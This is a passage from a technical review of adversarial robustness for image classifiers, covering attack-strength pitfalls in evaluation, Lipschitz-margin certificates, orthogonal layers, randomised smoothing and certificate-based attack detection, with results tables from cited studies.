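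Extra attack steps matter even for networks without a defence. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks with a small ℓ2 budget of 0.25. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct classifications under 10 steps of PGD but only 8.4% under 200, while another network lost just two points. Accuracy under the 10-step attack did not predict which networks would collapse under the longer one (rank correlation −0.006).

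A better predictor was the extra drop in logit margin from taking 10 attack steps instead of one, divided by the drop that the gradient at the image predicted. Its rank correlation with the later collapse was 0.811. Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points under the longer attack, including all 11 with the highest values of this measure but only five of the 11 that ranking by short-attack accuracy would select. The measure could save a lot of computing time, since the 200-step attacks took 41 GPU-hours and the 10-step attacks about two. It can help decide which networks need a stronger test but can't replace that test.

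Running an attack for more steps doesn't help if it maximises the wrong loss, as with GAIRAT. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an attack that judges each perturbation by the gap between the scores of the true class and one rival. The attack tries only the most promising rivals, so the computation it needs doesn't grow with the number of classes. Gao and colleagues propose it as a faster alternative to AutoAttack, which can take 100 times as much computation as 20 steps of PGD.

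The evidence for automatic detection is weaker than the reported figures suggest. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a combination of signals detects 92% of masking cases, and 67% without the signal it calls FOSC. But FOSC is only the average length of the loss gradient, so a network with vanishing gradients would pass. Talluri also chose the FOSC threshold on the same 12 known cases used to measure detection, and the difference between 92% and 67% is three of those cases.

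Results from gradient-free attacks also need careful interpretation. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared SPSA with PGD on several older kinds of classifier and two small networks. SPSA was weaker on all but one, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking, but a weak black-box attack can't establish that. Square Attack exposed the unstable TRADES runs because it was strong enough to find the errors that PGD missed.

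Smooth behaviour during an attack does not prove robustness either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The average loss curves and the alignment of successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the label changed separated the networks better, but counting those steps is already close to measuring robust accuracy.

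One of Pan's collapsed runs passed two checks. At the end of training, its accuracy on validation images was 59.2% under 10 steps of PGD, and the training attack's direction was still close to PGD's, with a cosine of 0.85. On test images, accuracy was 25.6% under 50 steps of PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution and that no check on validation images could have exposed the failure. Such memorisation would be surprising, since the validation images were held out of training. The validation accuracy was also measured with 10 steps of PGD rather than 50, so masking could explain at least part of the gap. Running AutoAttack on the validation images would help distinguish the two explanations.

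## Can a margin be guaranteed instead of estimated?

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin R, which can be no larger than the length of the perturbation found. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given length can change the label. The best certified network so far guarantees the correct label for about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images under ℓ2 perturbations of length up to 0.14, and for 56% up to 0.42. The guaranteed distances are usually well below the ones that attacks find.

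### The Lipschitz-margin bound

The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast the network's output can change. The logit vector z has the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L if, for every input x and perturbation δ,

‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖₂ ≤ L·‖δ‖₂

To change the label, a perturbation has to close the gap between the true class's logit and some rival's, which is at least φ(x). Suppose it lowers the true logit by a and raises the rival's by b, so that a + b ≥ φ(x). The logit vector then moves by at least √(a² + b²), which is never less than (a + b)/√2. Every successful perturbation therefore satisfies φ(x)/√2 ≤ L·‖δ‖₂, and this includes the shortest one:

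R(x) ≥ φ(x) / (√2·L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this bound in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The right-hand side is the certified radius, r. With φ = 1 and L = 1, r is 0.71, more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If the best available value of L is 40, r drops to 0.018, which is less than the effect of changing a single colour value by five steps out of 255.

Such overestimates are common because computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants, which can be far too large. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100 and the certified radius is 100 times too small.

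In a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' value of L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.97. Even an exact L can be a poor guide to the margin at a given image because, as Finlay and Oberman point out, L is global and may reflect a steep region far from that image.

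### Turning the bound into a training signal

Lipschitz-margin training starts from a target radius c. Before computing the cross-entropy, it adds √2·c·L to the logit of every wrong class. The true class then comes out ahead only if φ exceeds that amount, and

φ(x) − √2·c·L = √2·L·(r − c)

As in adversarial training of a linear classifier, scaling up the logits therefore helps only the images whose certified radius already exceeds c. If c is far too large, the network does best by giving every image the same output. The method estimates L at each update by tracking how much each layer can stretch a vector, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

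On the small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. This exceeds the median perturbation that fooled the ordinary network, so the median margin provably grew. The bound also became tighter, with L only 1.42 times the steepest slope found.

The results were weaker on a 16-layer network for SVHN. The median certified radius was only about 0.029. Clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%, but accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack of size 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%. The attack had no random restarts, so 55.1% may be too high, but training seems to have improved robustness far more than the certificate could prove.

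The certified radius is easy to differentiate:

∇θr = [ ∇θφ(x) − (φ(x)/L)·∇θL ] / (√2·L)

The gradient of the certified radius requires only the clean input and L, while the margin gradient also requires a search for x̂. For a linear classifier with the two logits φ/2 and −φ/2, √2·L equals the length of the weight vector for any weights, so the certified radius is exactly the margin and the two gradients are equal. The first term alone is the shortened gradient that Elsayed and colleagues used.

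In a deep network the two gradients differ. L is the same for every image, so the second term flattens the network wherever it is steepest, even if no image is nearby. But increasing r raises the proven minimum of R, whereas pushing away a boundary point that an attack found may leave R unchanged. R can still shrink while r grows, as long as R stays above r.

Training can raise r by increasing φ or reducing L. Fazlyab and colleagues' method, CRM, does both. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes CRM as maximising a "dynamic margin" while regularising the Lipschitz constant.

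### Layers with a constant of 1

Another approach is to build the network from layers whose constants are known in advance. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its constant is 1, and so is the product of any number of them. The difficulty is that an ordinary gradient step destroys this property. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, therefore train an unconstrained matrix V and compute the layer's weights from it:

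W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

If V is the column (3, 4), W is the reflection with rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). W stays orthogonal however training changes V. Some earlier methods only approximate orthogonality, through repeated calculation, and the error can invalidate the certificate.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead update the orthogonal matrices directly and reset each one to the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix after every epoch. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if it has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so it must be a shift, possibly with a sign flip. The resulting design takes little enough computation to train with two billion parameters.

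With L fixed at 1, r depends only on φ, so one way to increase r is to reward a larger φ on every image. An earlier method did this by subtracting γ·max(φ, 0) from the cross-entropy. Lai and colleagues argue that this wastes the network's limited capacity. A small L limits how well a network can fit arbitrary labels, and they prove that this puts a lower bound on the average margin loss. In their experiments, no image reached a logit margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ. The reward's gradient is also strongest on the most confident images, which need it least.

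Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, is

−T·(1 − p)^β·log p

where p is the true class's softmax probability after subtracting ξ from its logit and dividing all the logits by T. The main settings are ξ = 2, T = 0.75 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor (1 − p)^β is 0.71 at φ = 0, 0.31 at φ = 1 and 0.03 at φ = 2. An image therefore gradually loses influence as its logit margin grows, while the cutoffs in MMA and DyART remove the margin term all at once.

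| Loss, CIFAR-100 | Median certified radius | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 |
| Cross-entropy with a reward for every margin | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 |

Rewarding every margin still beat plain cross-entropy at the median, so by this measure it was inefficient but not harmful. The new loss helped most on ImageNet, where certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 17.5% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-10, the larger network gained 0.4 points at 36/255 and lost 0.5 points at 108/255. This pattern fits the capacity argument, since a harder dataset leaves less spare capacity.

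### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't need the network's Lipschitz constant. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let p be the probability that the network chooses this class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

r = σ·q(p)

can change the winning class, where q(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network answers "cat" on 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies. The true p could be slightly below 99%, so the method uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9% confidence, here about 98.7%. Then q(p) is about 2.21 and r is 1.11. "With high probability" covers only this sampling step: at most one time in 1,000, an unlucky draw puts the limit above the true p, and the certificate may be wrong.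 It doesn't mean that one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If the limit is correct, no perturbation shorter than 1.11 can change the winner. MACER, as Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trains the smoothed classifier directly to maximise this radius. A count of votes has no useful gradient, so such training needs a smooth substitute for p, such as the average softmax probability over noisy copies, but it needs no boundary point. On CIFAR-10, MACER certified 59% of images at a budget of 0.5, compared with 43% for ordinary training on noisy images.

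The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image, and voting is slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, while a Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothing also works poorly on a network trained without noise.

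The choice of σ is also a compromise, because small noise gives better accuracy at small radii but large radii require large noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The certificate holds only where that choice stays the same, so the method also certifies the choice and adds the two error probabilities. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, its certified accuracy was 16% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than that of earlier methods with adaptive noise. It takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

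### Certified results and the gap to attacks

Among Lipschitz networks, LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy in Hu and colleagues' comparisons on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 with generated training images. Hedayatnia and colleagues report some of the strongest smoothing results. They remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying, and fine-tune the classifier on noise whose denoised images mislead it most. All budgets below are in ℓ2.

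| Method | Dataset | Clean | Budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, no generated images | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 0.14 | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, generated images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | 75.2% | 0.5 | 62.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, trained for a larger budget | ImageNet | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
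| Smoothing with a diffusion model | ImageNet | 79% | 1.0 | 64% |

Smoothing is clearly ahead at the larger budgets. Its 64% on ImageNet comes from only 100 images, so it could be off by about nine points either way, but LipNeXt is more than 40 points behind. The smoothing result relies on a large pretrained classifier and diffusion model.

These guarantees are weak against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.42 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

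Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on one of their certified CIFAR-10 networks, which allows a direct comparison at the same norm and budget:

| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns. At the largest budget, more than a fifth of the images are undecided because their certified distance is smaller than the budget but no attack has succeeded. Given AutoAttack's record, most of them are probably robust.

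Certification also lowers clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues studied had almost 16 points higher clean accuracy than the smoothed classifier, while its accuracy under attack was only slightly higher than the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy.

### Detecting attacks with the same bound

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the bound to the altered image instead of the original. If an attacker changes the label with a perturbation of size at most ε, the altered image must lie within ε of the boundary, so the gap between its two highest logits is at most √2·L·ε. A detector that rejects every input with a gap that small will catch every successful attack of size at most ε, regardless of the method used to find it.

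With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the detector rejects any input whose gap is 0.71 or less, including every correctly classified clean image whose certified radius is 0.5 or less. When L is known, detection therefore protects no more clean images than the ordinary certificate does, but it rejects inputs that might otherwise be misclassified.

For pretrained networks without a useful global L, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value from perturbed copies of the input. The guarantee then holds only for attacked images where this estimate is large enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks.

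On a CIFAR-10 network of the same design at ε = 0.5, one detector refused 93.6% of clean images, which would make the classifier nearly useless. After the network was adversarially trained, the detector refused 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of attacks. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a much smaller budget of 0.1, the method caught all the attacks tested and refused only 3.6% of clean images.
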